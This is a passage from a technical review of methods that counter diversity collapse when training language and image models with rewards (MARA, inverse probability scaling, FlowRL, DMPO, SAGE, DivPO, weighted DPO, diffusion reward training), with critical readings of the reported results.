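GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They used a range of penalty strengths and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often and still followed the format.

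This task closely resembles the A, B, C example, but it supports the theory only in part. The ordinary target keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The ordinary runs collapsed completely, so unless that model almost never wrote 2, they also lost variety during training that their target would have kept. MARA seems to help with this too, because the rarer number gets a higher reward whenever the policy samples it.

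The next experiment used real chat prompts, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model. A separate reward model scored the results:

| Training | Separate reward score | Word-sequence diversity | Difference in meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
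| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. MARA was added to an algorithm of this type, so RLOO is the fairest baseline. With forward KL, MARA raised the number of distinct answers from 3.88 to 4.62, a gain of about twice the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are independent. The gain with reverse KL was well within the margin of error. Every trained version's answers varied less in meaning, as measured with embeddings, than the original model's.

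In the last experiment, on drug discovery, a chemical language model generated molecules as strings of text. The reward combined predicted binding strength with how easily chemists could make the molecule. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established training method, and ran two versions of the task with five seeds each. In the SYNTH version, the average number of unique molecules scoring at least 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834. In the stricter ALL-AMIDE version, which limits the chemical reactions allowed, the number scoring at least 0.85 rose from 1,098 to 1,235, and finding the first 100 molecules at that level took 3,943 evaluations instead of 4,360.

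Broad structural diversity did not clearly improve. One measure, a count called Circles, fell from 67 to 59 on SYNTH at the 0.80 threshold and changed by at most 1 in the other three comparisons. MARA does not optimise for this kind of diversity, and two molecules that differ by a single atom count as two separate outputs.

### Dividing the reward by how often an outcome occurs

Another way to help B is to divide its reward by its probability under the current policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* calls this inverse probability scaling. The division cancels the extra reinforcement that common outcomes get from being sampled more often, and the average change in an outcome's raw score becomes

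change in raw score of outcome i = rᵢ − pᵢ × (sum of all rewards)

where rᵢ is the reward and pᵢ the current probability. In the example, the rewards sum to 2, so the change is 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 for A, +0.98 for B and −0.78 for C. A's raw score falls because A has more than its share, but its probability still rises at first because C's score falls faster. The changes stop when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

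p*ᵢ = rᵢ / (sum of all rewards)

This gives A and B half the probability each. If B's reward were slightly lower than A's, its share would be only slightly below half, as with Darling. Adding a KL penalty to inverse probability scaling moves the result partway back towards the reference model.

The software does not know the true probabilities, so it uses frequencies within a group:

scaled reward = r / max(frequency, ε)

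The floor ε prevents extreme rewards. Suppose a group contains ten As, one B and five Cs. Each A's reward of 1 is divided by A's frequency, 0.625, to give 1.6. B's frequency is 0.0625, which would give 16, but a floor of 0.2 reduces this to 5.

This requires a rule for deciding when two outputs count as the same outcome. If every free-text answer in a group of 16 were its own outcome, all the frequencies would be 1/16 and the scaling would change nothing. Conversely, when a mathematics problem has one right number, all correct solutions share one outcome. In the paper's test on a small grid, the policy reached both rewarded destinations about equally often but used only a few of the routes to each.

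The method suits HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which many hypotheses fit the evidence and the full list of valid answers is known. One puzzle type asks for diagrams of cause and effect among four variables. The experiments trained Gemma-3 4B, a Google model, and measured the share of valid answers that turned up in repeated samples:

| Training | Cause and effect | 3D structures | Logical expressions |
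|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the method is sensitive to its settings. The 43.9% for cause and effect is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and floor, and came from groups of 16 with a floor of 0.2. With the same floor, groups of 32 gave 25.6%, and groups of 4 gave 17.6%, barely above GRPO.

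The paper also reports large gains in molecule design, on tasks with the same names as those in the MARA experiments. On ALL-AMIDE, the number of molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 1 with the REINVENT baseline to 1,478. However, REINVENT found 5,433 in the experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues. The two set-ups may differ, but the gain is hard to interpret when the baseline found only one molecule.

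### GFlowNets and FlowRL

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, introduced in 2021, also aim to sample each object in proportion to its reward. For text, where each output can be written in only one order, the training condition is simple. If w(y) is the weight that an output should have, the policy is right when

log Z + log π(y) − log w(y) = 0

for every output, where Z is the sum of all the weights. Training minimises the square of the left side, a method called trajectory balance. With weights of 1 for A and B, Z is 2, so the left side is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for A and log(0.01/0.5) = −3.91 for B. The policy needs to produce A slightly less and B much more. (C would need a small positive weight, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.)

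Z is a sum over all possible texts, so it has to be estimated. *FlowRL* (2025) trains an extra network to predict it for each prompt, and reports better results than GRPO and PPO on mathematics and programming. *GFlowRL* (2026) instead estimates Z from the sampled group, because training the network together with a very large policy was unstable.

Papers that propose rival methods have found less benefit from FlowRL. On HypoSpace, it recovered fewer valid answers than GRPO in two of the three puzzle types. *Beyond Mode Collapse* tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, where it averaged 40.2%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, so these results are weak evidence against FlowRL. They do show that a policy trained toward a spread-out target may not end up spread out itself.

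### Matching a distribution within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* introduces Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which avoids estimating Z over all texts by working only with the answers in a group. The target share of answer i is

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

where α controls how sharply the shares depend on reward. The policy's own share, qᵢ, has the same form, with the answer's average log-probability per token in place of rᵢ/α. The full loss is

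loss = GRPO loss + λ × average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The squared difference is more stable than a KL divergence when the policy assigns very little probability to an answer. Results were best with λ between 0.3 and 0.7 and α between 0.8 and 1.2.

With α = 1 and four answers that earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the target shares are 37%, 37%, 13% and 13%. These shares describe probability per token, so the ratio of 2.7 between right and wrong answers becomes e¹⁰⁰ over answers of 100 tokens. Likewise, a reward difference of 0.1 would make one 100-token answer about 22,000 times as likely as another. The paper claims that a perfect match would make the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α), but this does not follow when the loss compares averages per token.

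The DMPO experiments used ten kinds of hard optimisation problem, such as finding a short route through many cities. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a conventional solver and counts an invalid solution as zero. On problems written as text, DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. On problems shown as images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. DMPO also averaged 44.5% on the six mathematics benchmarks, 2 points above GRPO.

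These measures show that the answers improved, but they don't show that the answers became more varied. The paper treats a policy that finds valid but mediocre solutions as collapsed, although such a policy could produce many different ones. DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's during training. Without the GRPO loss, the matching term scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone, although the table reporting this seems to mix figures from the text and image versions.

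### Changing the reference model

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, keep the reward and the KL penalty but change the distribution that the penalty pulls towards. They multiply the reference model's probabilities by a guide function q(y), which makes the target

π*(y) ∝ q(y) π_ref(y) exp( R(y)/β )

A guide function q(y) equal to 60 for B and 1 for A would make them equally likely. This has the same effect as adding β log q(y) to the reward. At β = 0.1, this adds 0.41 to B's reward, the same as MARA's bonus.

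The difficulty is choosing q without knowing which rare outputs are good. Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable guide function can bring a rare correct answer into the range that sampling is likely to find, but the proof doesn't provide one. Their best practical version uses the policy's entropy at each token, Hₜ:

qₜ = 1 + γ max(Hₜ − h, 0)

The guide function for a whole answer is the product of these values. If γ is 0.5 and h is 1 nat, a position with 2 nats of entropy has a value of 1.5, and ten such positions give a product of about 58. But at any one position, qₜ is the same for every token the policy could choose. The guide function therefore favours answers with many uncertain positions, without favouring the rarer token at any of them. It also applies to wrong answers.

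Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and averaged the results over three benchmarks and five seeds:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| SAGE, random guide function | 26.7% | 72.2% |
| SAGE, entropy guide function | 28.4% | 72.9% |

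The gains over GRPO are small. On each benchmark, the gain in pass@1 was smaller than the variation between seeds, and even a random guide function recovered about half of the gain in pass@256. There is some evidence that the trained model solves problems differently. On AIME problems, 3.3% of its correct solutions used proof by contradiction, up from 0.8% under GRPO, although these proofs were identified by a keyword search. With a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, pass@64 was 77.4%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 77.8% for the original model.

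SAGE cannot reach outputs that the reference model gives zero probability. To reach them, Lee and colleagues suggest training on solutions from a stronger model.

### Errors above the threshold

A distribution that gives every good output equal probability depends heavily on the test for "good". Suppose a checker correctly passes A and B but also passes 98 broken outputs, each of which has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the ordinary KL target would give the broken outputs about 0.016% of the probability in total. MARA's target would give them 98%, because it assigns all 100 outputs the same probability. Inverse probability scaling would do the same if each broken output counted as a separate outcome.

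Training might never reach that target, since the policy would at first sample one of these outputs only about once in 10,000 attempts. But when it did, MARA would give the broken output a reward of about 2.33, compared with 1.41 for B and 1 for A. A low reference probability is weak evidence that an output is bad. The ordinary penalty uses that evidence, but MARA stops using it once an answer passes the threshold.

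The methods differ when the reward model badly overrates an output. MARA gives that output the same probability as any other good output, however high its score. Inverse probability scaling assigns probability in proportion to reward, so an output that scored 10 would get 83% of the probability if A and B scored 1 each. SAGE has no threshold and does not make good outputs equally probable, but its guide function can favour a wrong answer just because the policy was uncertain while writing it.

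Most of the experiments used exact checks, so they cannot reveal this weakness. The main exception is MARA's chat experiment, where the separate reward model scored MARA higher than either baseline. This suggests MARA did not spread errors widely there, unless both reward models made the same mistakes. The paper on inverse probability scaling warns that greater diversity can also preserve undesirable outputs if the reward allows them, and recommends toxicity filters and checks of chemical validity for molecule design.

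### When the model cannot represent the target

All these methods assume that the policy can come close to the chosen distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that when it can't, training with a weak KL penalty may collapse even though the target is diverse. For rewards of 0 and 1, the difference between two policies on the penalised objective is

difference = (difference in share of valid outputs) − β × (difference in KL divergence from the reference model)

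As β gets smaller, the first term dominates. In one of his examples, three of five outputs are valid. One policy gives valid outputs 93% of the time and almost matches the reference model with its invalid outputs removed. Another gives valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. From his figures, the second policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064.

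This would not matter with a perfectly flexible model, because a fully valid and diverse policy would beat both. But a language model can easily learn to repeat one valid answer, since it only has to learn the next token at each step. To cover all valid answers in the right proportions, it must coordinate its choices at every point where answers diverge, and for some checks no standard language model can do this exactly.

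Dymetman showed the effect with a model small enough to calculate exactly. The outputs were sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence was valid if its first and last tokens matched. The policy's choice of the third token could depend only on the second, not the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence.

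The same small model could have stayed much closer to the diverse target, but most of its outputs would have been invalid. Its best fit by forward KL divergence was only 39% valid, barely above the 35% it started from. MARA would probably not prevent the collapse here, because the diverse policy loses 0.61 of the reward for validity, while at β = 0.1 the entropy of 27 possible sequences can add at most 0.33 to the objective.

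Large language models are far more flexible than this one, and Dymetman describes the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. He also notes that the same β has different effects with different reference models. For a target in which 90% of outputs are valid, β should be about 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's outputs are valid and 0.45 if half are. A single model's success rate also varies between questions, so a β that suits hard questions could push too strongly towards validity on easier ones.

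He suggests aiming directly at the reference model with its mistakes removed, using a divergence that rewards coverage. Reverse KL cannot be used for this, because it is infinite for any policy that ever makes a mistake. Kruszewski and colleagues, with Dymetman as a co-author, use a family of divergences with an adjustable setting. Forward KL, at one end, preserves more diversity but allows more wrong answers, and moving towards reverse KL reduces both. This could stop training from losing B altogether, but A is still 60 times as likely as B in the target.

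## Loss functions that favour unusual examples

Reinforcement learning can make a rare good output more common only after the policy has sampled it. A fixed training set can include that output from the start, and how much the policy learns from it then depends on the loss.

### Why typical answers dominate

Supervised training on N example answers usually minimises their average surprise:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log π(yᵢ)

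If 99 of 100 example answers to a prompt are A and one is B, the loss is lowest when the policy produces A 99% of the time and B 1%. Counting B's term 99 times would move the minimum to an even split. Several of the losses below reweight examples in this way, and the hard part is deciding which rare examples to upweight.

Preference training usually narrows the range of a model's outputs further. In the common recipe for DPO, developers sample several answers, score them, and pair the highest scorer with the lowest. As Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss ignores any other answers that scored just as high as the top one.

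Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured the narrowing in short stories. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised training and then DPO. Scored by a model from the other family, the trained models' stories were less surprising per token than the base models' stories, by 7.0 to 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr. When the same models judged pairs of stories, training barely increased their preference for predictable writing, but it made their choices depend more on the stories' length and order.

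### Early losses against dull and repetitive output

Early neural chatbots answered almost anything with "I don't know". Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, scored replies by a form of mutual information, which measures how strongly a reply depends on the message:

score = log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

The second term lowers the score of replies that are common whatever the message. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 2% after a certain message and 1% in general. With λ = 1, its score is log 2, or 0.69. A specific reply with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.001% scores log 100, or 4.6. But a garbled reply with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁵ scores even higher, at 6.9, so one version of the method applied the penalty only to the first few words. Li, Galley and colleagues used the score to choose replies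 from a model they had trained in the ordinary way. Instruction tuning and preference training have since largely replaced this method.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, tackled repetition by adding a penalty at each token:

loss = −log π(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − π(c))

The sum runs over unwanted tokens c, such as words already used in the text, but never includes the correct token. With α = 1, an unwanted word adds 0.69 to the loss if its probability is 0.5 and only 0.01 if its probability is 0.01. Developers now more often deal with repetition when they generate text. For example, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used a repetition penalty when sampling stories in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*. Preference losses have a somewhat similar effect because they lower the probability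 of whole rejected answers.

For images, Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) proposed *Creative Adversarial Networks*. In an adversarial network, a generator makes pictures and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. Here the discriminator also guessed which of K artistic styles each picture belonged to, and the generator minimised

loss = log(1 − D) − Σ [ (1/K) log pₖ + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − pₖ) ]

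D is the discriminator's probability that the picture is real art, and pₖ is its probability for style k. The sum over styles is best for the generator when every style is equally likely, at 4% each for 25 styles. A picture therefore had to pass as art without clearly belonging to any style. A muddled picture is also hard to classify, and only the first term discourages it. Diffusion models, which developers steer mainly with rewards and further training, have since largely replaced adversarial networks.

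### Choosing the rarest good answer

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps DPO's loss but changes which answers go into each pair. It samples a pool of answers and scores them with a reward model. It then forms a good set from the answers in the top ρ percent of the score range and a poor set from those in the bottom ρ percent, where ρ is adjustable. The preferred answer is the rarest in the good set, and the rejected answer is the most common in the poor set.

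This invented example has six kinds of story about a lighthouse:

| Story | Score | Probability under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The keeper saves a ship in a storm | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| The keeper finds a message in a bottle | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| The lamp falls in love with a ferry | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| The keeper does his chores and goes to bed | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| A storm story that stops halfway | 0.20 | 0.12 |
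| Unconnected phrases about the sea | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The scores span 0.80, so with ρ = 25% the good set starts at 0.70 and the poor set ends at 0.30. Ordinary DPO would use the rescue story as the chosen answer and the unconnected phrases as the rejected one. DivPO instead uses the lamp's love story as the chosen answer and the unfinished storm story as the rejected one. With ρ = 50%, the chores story joins the poor set and becomes the rejected answer because it is the most common in that set.

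Lanchantin and colleagues first tested this on a single prompt, which asked for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so they drew both the preferred and the rejected answer from the valid ones, and added some pairs of valid and invalid answers to protect quality. They sampled 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid answers:

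| Model and training | Average share of different values | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 24.07% | 45.51% |
| GPT-4o | 1.22% | 100.00% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.44% | 99.25% |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.01% | 98.73% |
| DPO, new pairs during training | 8.54% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, new pairs during training | 54.14% | 99.80% |

The DivPO rows use word frequency to measure rarity. More than 10% of the people the original Llama model generated were named Astrid. Sampling new pairs during training made DivPO more diverse but made DPO collapse further, because DPO's training answers became less varied along with the policy. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the difference in percentage points between 54.14% and 8.54%, and the first figure is more than six times the second. The format check would accept a nonexistent city, and training and testing used the same prompt.

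In a harder test, models had to give five keywords for a story with a given title, with 5,000 titles for training and 1,000 for testing. With ρ = 30%, DivPO's answers contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers from the DPO model used 31 different words, with "witness" appearing 11 times, while 16 from the DivPO model used 58. Both sets of answers had the same average quality score. But the same reward model selected the training pairs and scored quality, and these tests included no human ratings.

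### Weighting pairs by how unusual the winner is

Chung and colleagues kept the original pairs and gave more weight to those with an unusual winner. Their version of DPO multiplies each pair's usual loss by the winner's deviation, which is its average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. They rescale the deviations for each prompt so that the smallest is 0 and the total equals the number of stories. If three stories have average distances of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60, their weights are 0, 0.6 and 2.4. A pair in which the most typical story wins has no effect on training. The best-performing version combined distance in meaning with distance in style by multiplying the square roots of the two rescaled values.

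If one answer always beats another, widening the gap between them keeps lowering the loss, whatever the weight. The weight then affects only how much the pair changes the policy before training ends. If judgements conflict, the weights also change the optimum. Suppose people are evenly split between A and B, the reference model produces A 60 times as often as B, and each win for B counts four times as much as a win for A. The optimum is then the same as if B had won 80% of unweighted comparisons. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would be about 17,000 times as likely to produce B as A.

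The training data were about 421,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, with upvotes as the measure of quality. The weighting had no effect on the half of the prompts that had only two stories, because two stories are equally far from each other.

For the human ratings, five of the paper's authors compared sets of four summarised stories without knowing which model had written them. Three people judged each comparison, and the majority decided. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with weighted DPO:

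| Question | Weighted DPO | GPT-4o | Weighted DPO | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which set has the best story? | 68% | 24% | 50% | 34% |
| Which set is more diverse? | 100% | 0% | 62% | 26% |

The difference in diversity from ordinary DPO was statistically significant, but the difference in quality was not. Raters agreed only slightly about diversity (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Ordinary DPO is a better comparison than GPT-4o for testing the weights, because GPT-4o had not been trained on these human stories.

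Some of the variety may come from stories drifting from the prompt. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," all four of GPT-4o's stories were about a new ruler or manager full of self-doubt. Weighted DPO produced one about a young bear prince, but also one about a child who meets spirits while diving, whose connection to the prompt is hard to see from its summary.

Quality fell when Chung and colleagues allowed at most four stories per prompt, probably because more pairs then had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 or using better stories as winners restored most of the lost quality but removed some of the added diversity. Both versions were still more diverse than DivPO, which the researchers had adapted to the same data.

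### Adding novelty, surprise and quality

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended the weight to four properties of the winning answer:

weight = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

Diversity is an answer's average distance from the other preferred answers to the prompt. Novelty is based on how much the spread in meaning among an answer's words differs from that of the other answers, in either direction, so an answer with an unusually narrow vocabulary also counts as novel. A separate language model scores surprise, and a reward model scores quality. The software rescales all four scores to between 0 and 1. With every λ set to 1, a conventional winner with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, in that order, has a weight of 1.3, while a more unusual one with 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 has twice that, 2.6.

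The training pairs came from psychological tests of creativity, such as finding new uses for an object. The researchers built 42,058 pairs from more than 200,000 responses that people had rated. In each pair, the winner scored at least 5 points higher than the loser on a scale from 10 to 50. Human ratings determined the winner, so a high surprise score could make a pair count for more but not change which response won.

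The trained Llama and Mistral models scored higher than the baselines on novelty, diversity and surprise, but the training weights used the same measures. Adding quality to the weights improved quality but reduced the gains in the other properties. In the human study, 15 people made 320 comparisons of answers to four sentence-completion prompts, and judged the version weighted for novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than every baseline. With four baselines and five trained versions, there were only about 16 comparisons per pairing, and the answers compared were each model's best according to an automatic creativity score.

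Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic responses, even when the prompt did not ask for them. The dataset includes tests of "malevolent creativity", in which a harmful idea can earn a high rating.

### Learning where to be creative

*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) changes the training examples but not the next-token loss. It starts from the observation that base models usually produce more varied output than the versions trained to follow instructions. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites earlier work in which base models also did better at tasks that need unpredictable output, including creative writing.

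Two models write each training answer together. The base model supplies a token where the next word is uncertain, and the instruction-trained model supplies the predictable words and punctuation. The software puts special markers around the base model's passages. Sahu and colleagues then fine-tune the instruction-trained model on 12,000 of these answers. The fine-tuned model inserts the markers itself and works without the base model.

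They compared plots by having a language model turn each story into a diagram of characters and events and estimate how many edits separate one diagram from another. Language models also rated relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5, and a reward model rated the writing from 1 to 10:

| Model and training | Difference in plot | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.366 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
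| Creative Preference Optimization | 0.514 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| Same examples without markers | 0.523 | 3.42 | 5.85 |
| CreativeInstruct | 0.545 | 3.39 | 6.65 |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 0.466 | 4.76 | 7.39 |
| Same examples without markers | 0.376 | 4.17 | 5.76 |
| CreativeInstruct | 0.478 | 4.01 | 6.32 |

For Llama, most of the gain in plot variety came from the examples, and the markers mainly improved the writing. The result for Qwen3-32B was much weaker, perhaps because its base model is not public and the examples came from an older Qwen model. Relevance fell for all five models tested.

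Three human annotators compared stories on 50 topics and judged CreativeInstruct's more creative than the original Llama model's 70.3% of the time. They judged its stories more diverse 57.4% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Sahu and colleagues left out the quality ratings because the annotators disagreed so much about them.

The same training may also help later reinforcement learning. After GRPO on mathematics problems, a Qwen3-8B model that started from CreativeInstruct scored 45.9% on the MATH test, against 40.9% for one that started from the ordinary model, but the 5-point lead already existed before GRPO. Problems from the AMC contests give better evidence that the added variety helped exploration, because the two models scored almost the same before GRPO and reached 47.8% and 43.8% after it.

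### The case against next-token training

A separate criticism is that the next-token loss itself discourages planning. For example, a quiz writer who must name two actors and then the film they both appeared in has to choose the film first. During training, a language model sees the correct names before it predicts the film, so it can learn to recall the film from the names. It gets much less practice at choosing a film and working backwards to two suitable names.

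In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built small artificial tasks that require such a hidden choice. Some involve finding new connections in a network of abstract facts, as in wordplay or analogies, and others constructing new patterns that obey given rules, as in designing a mathematics problem or a protein. They argue that next-token training is short-sighted on these tasks and memorises too much of the training data.

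Two alternatives produced more diverse and original answers. Teacherless training makes the network predict several tokens without being given the correct ones before them, so it cannot use the names to find the film. Text diffusion models refine many positions together instead of writing from left to right. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried seed-conditioning, which adds randomness at the input. It worked about as well as sampling at a higher temperature, and sometimes better. A random input can in principle determine the whole plan at the start, whereas temperature adds a separate random choice at every word.

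Nagarajan and colleagues describe their tasks as a loose abstraction of real creative work, so the results are weak evidence about novels or research ideas. A model that reasons before answering can write down the film before it names the actors, which probably makes the task somewhat easier without changing the loss.

### Rare mistakes and displaced probability

Like novelty rewards, these losses favour rare mistakes unless something filters them out. In the lighthouse example, if the reward model wrongly scored the unconnected phrases at 0.75, DivPO would choose them as the preferred answer because they would be the rarest in the good set. Larger pools increase this risk. If 1% of a model's answers are broken but score well, a pool of 100 contains at least one 63% of the time.

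*DIVE* (2025) repeatedly trains a model on its own answers, removing extreme outliers before selecting a varied set. Its filter uses distances between embeddings, so it could also discard an excellent answer that resembles nothing else. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead supplies the model with examples by continuing pre-training on a curated collection of creative writing before any reinforcement learning.

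Another problem with losses that lower the probability of unwanted text is that they don't specify what should replace it. DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. If the policy becomes half as likely to produce the preferred answer and a hundredth as likely to produce the rejected one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52 at β = 0.1, even though both are now less likely. The lost probability may go to answers that nobody judged, as in the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues.

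The probability that an unlikelihood penalty takes away from a token tends to go to the tokens that were already the next most likely, so penalising one cliché may promote another. For example, the original Llama model in the CreativeInstruct study repeatedly began stories with "I woke up to an eerie silence". Penalising only that sentence could lead the model to overuse its second most likely opening instead.

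Measures of wording or embeddings can miss similarities in how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that both became uniform even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. It tentatively suggests that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the data, so a model can vary names, settings and vocabulary while its stories keep the same emotional arc.

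## Rewards and regularisation in image generators

Image generators lose variety under reward training for much the same reasons as language models, but a flawed reward causes different defects in images, such as garish colours, empty backgrounds and people with extra limbs. Few properties of an image can be judged definitively right or wrong, so nearly every reward is a rough proxy.

### Training on a reward across many steps

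A diffusion model takes many denoising steps to make an image, but only the finished image gets a reward. Developers have two main ways to use that single reward to adjust each step.

One approach treats each denoising step as an action. The state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The network predicts an average for the next image and the software adds a little random noise, so the software can calculate the probability of each action. If the finished image scores well, the update makes the actions that led to it more likely, just as it would for the tokens of a good answer from a language model.

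DDPO (2023) applied this idea to diffusion models, and Flow-GRPO (2025) extended it to flow models. Flow models also turn noise into images step by step, but they normally add no new noise along the way. Without that randomness there would be no choices to reinforce, so Flow-GRPO uses a sampler that adds noise during generation.

GRPO gives every step in generating an image the same advantage, although some steps matter more than others. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) instead used PPO with a value function that predicts the final reward from the noisy image at each step. They built the value function from a copy of the diffusion model, which, unlike most image-reading networks, was trained on noisy images. They tested the method on GenEval, which automatically checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers,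 colours and positions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.639 with their method and 0.589 with GRPO. The newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.976 with their method and 0.962 with GRPO.

The other way is to pass the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps to the image generator's weights. This is possible because many reward models are neural networks that take an image as input, so software can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. DRaFT, also from 2023, works this way. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used the version they considered the most stable, which goes back through only the last of 25 steps.

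DRaFT needs far fewer sampled images than reinforcement learning because it uses the reward's gradient, which gives the direction of improvement, as well as the score. However, it works only with rewards that change smoothly with the pixels. A count of correctly drawn letters doesn't change smoothly, so developers use reinforcement learning for such rewards.

### The KL penalty along a path

Nobody can easily calculate how probable a finished image is under a diffusion model, because countless paths of noisy images could lead to it. Developers therefore apply the KL penalty to the path. At each step, both the policy and the reference model predict the noise in the same image, and the penalty adds up the squared differences:

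penalty = λ Σ ‖ε(xₜ) − ε_ref(xₜ)‖²

Here xₜ is the noisy image at step t, ε and ε_ref are the two predictions, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The squares appear because the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. The sum of these divergences over the steps is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images. The bound can be loose because two models can produce the same images through different sequences of noisy images.

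Small changes also add up quickly to a large KL divergence. If training shifts the average of each of the 10,000 numbers in a noisy image by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the divergence grows by 0.5 nats per denoising step, or 25 nats over 50 steps. KL figures for images are therefore not comparable with those for text.

The right strength also depends on the model. Jena and colleagues tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 50. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced its best-looking images at 0.1 and broke down at 10, but the larger Stable Diffusion XL produced good images at 10. Each value required a separate run of 32 GPU-hours.

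### What each reward did to the images

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on one model, Janus-Pro. It writes an image as a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, but the rewards are the same ones that developers use with diffusion models. They trained it for about 3,000 steps with each reward:

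| Training reward | What it scores | What the images became |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | How much people would like the image, as predicted by a model trained on human choices | Vivid and over-saturated, with less accurate objects |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds what the prompt asked for | Simple scenes centred on the objects, less varied and less realistic |
| ORM | Whether a language model that can read images thinks the picture matches the prompt | Much the same as with Grounding DINO |
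| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both | More balanced scores, but still over-saturated |

Hong and colleagues detected these changes partly by tracking eight scores during training. Each model improved on its own reward and on closely related scores, while other scores fell. With HPS as the reward, for example, the aesthetic score rose but the images matched their prompts less well. Soon after step 1,200 of that run, the scores began to collapse. Three broader scores did not improve consistently under any reward.

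Comparing scores did not reveal the most common fault, which the researchers found by looking at the pictures. Under every reward, the model produced bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards had allowed this, they collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with artefacts and one without, and counted how often each reward model preferred the clean image. A tie counted as half:

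| Reward model | Preferred the clean image | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 53% | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% | 0 |
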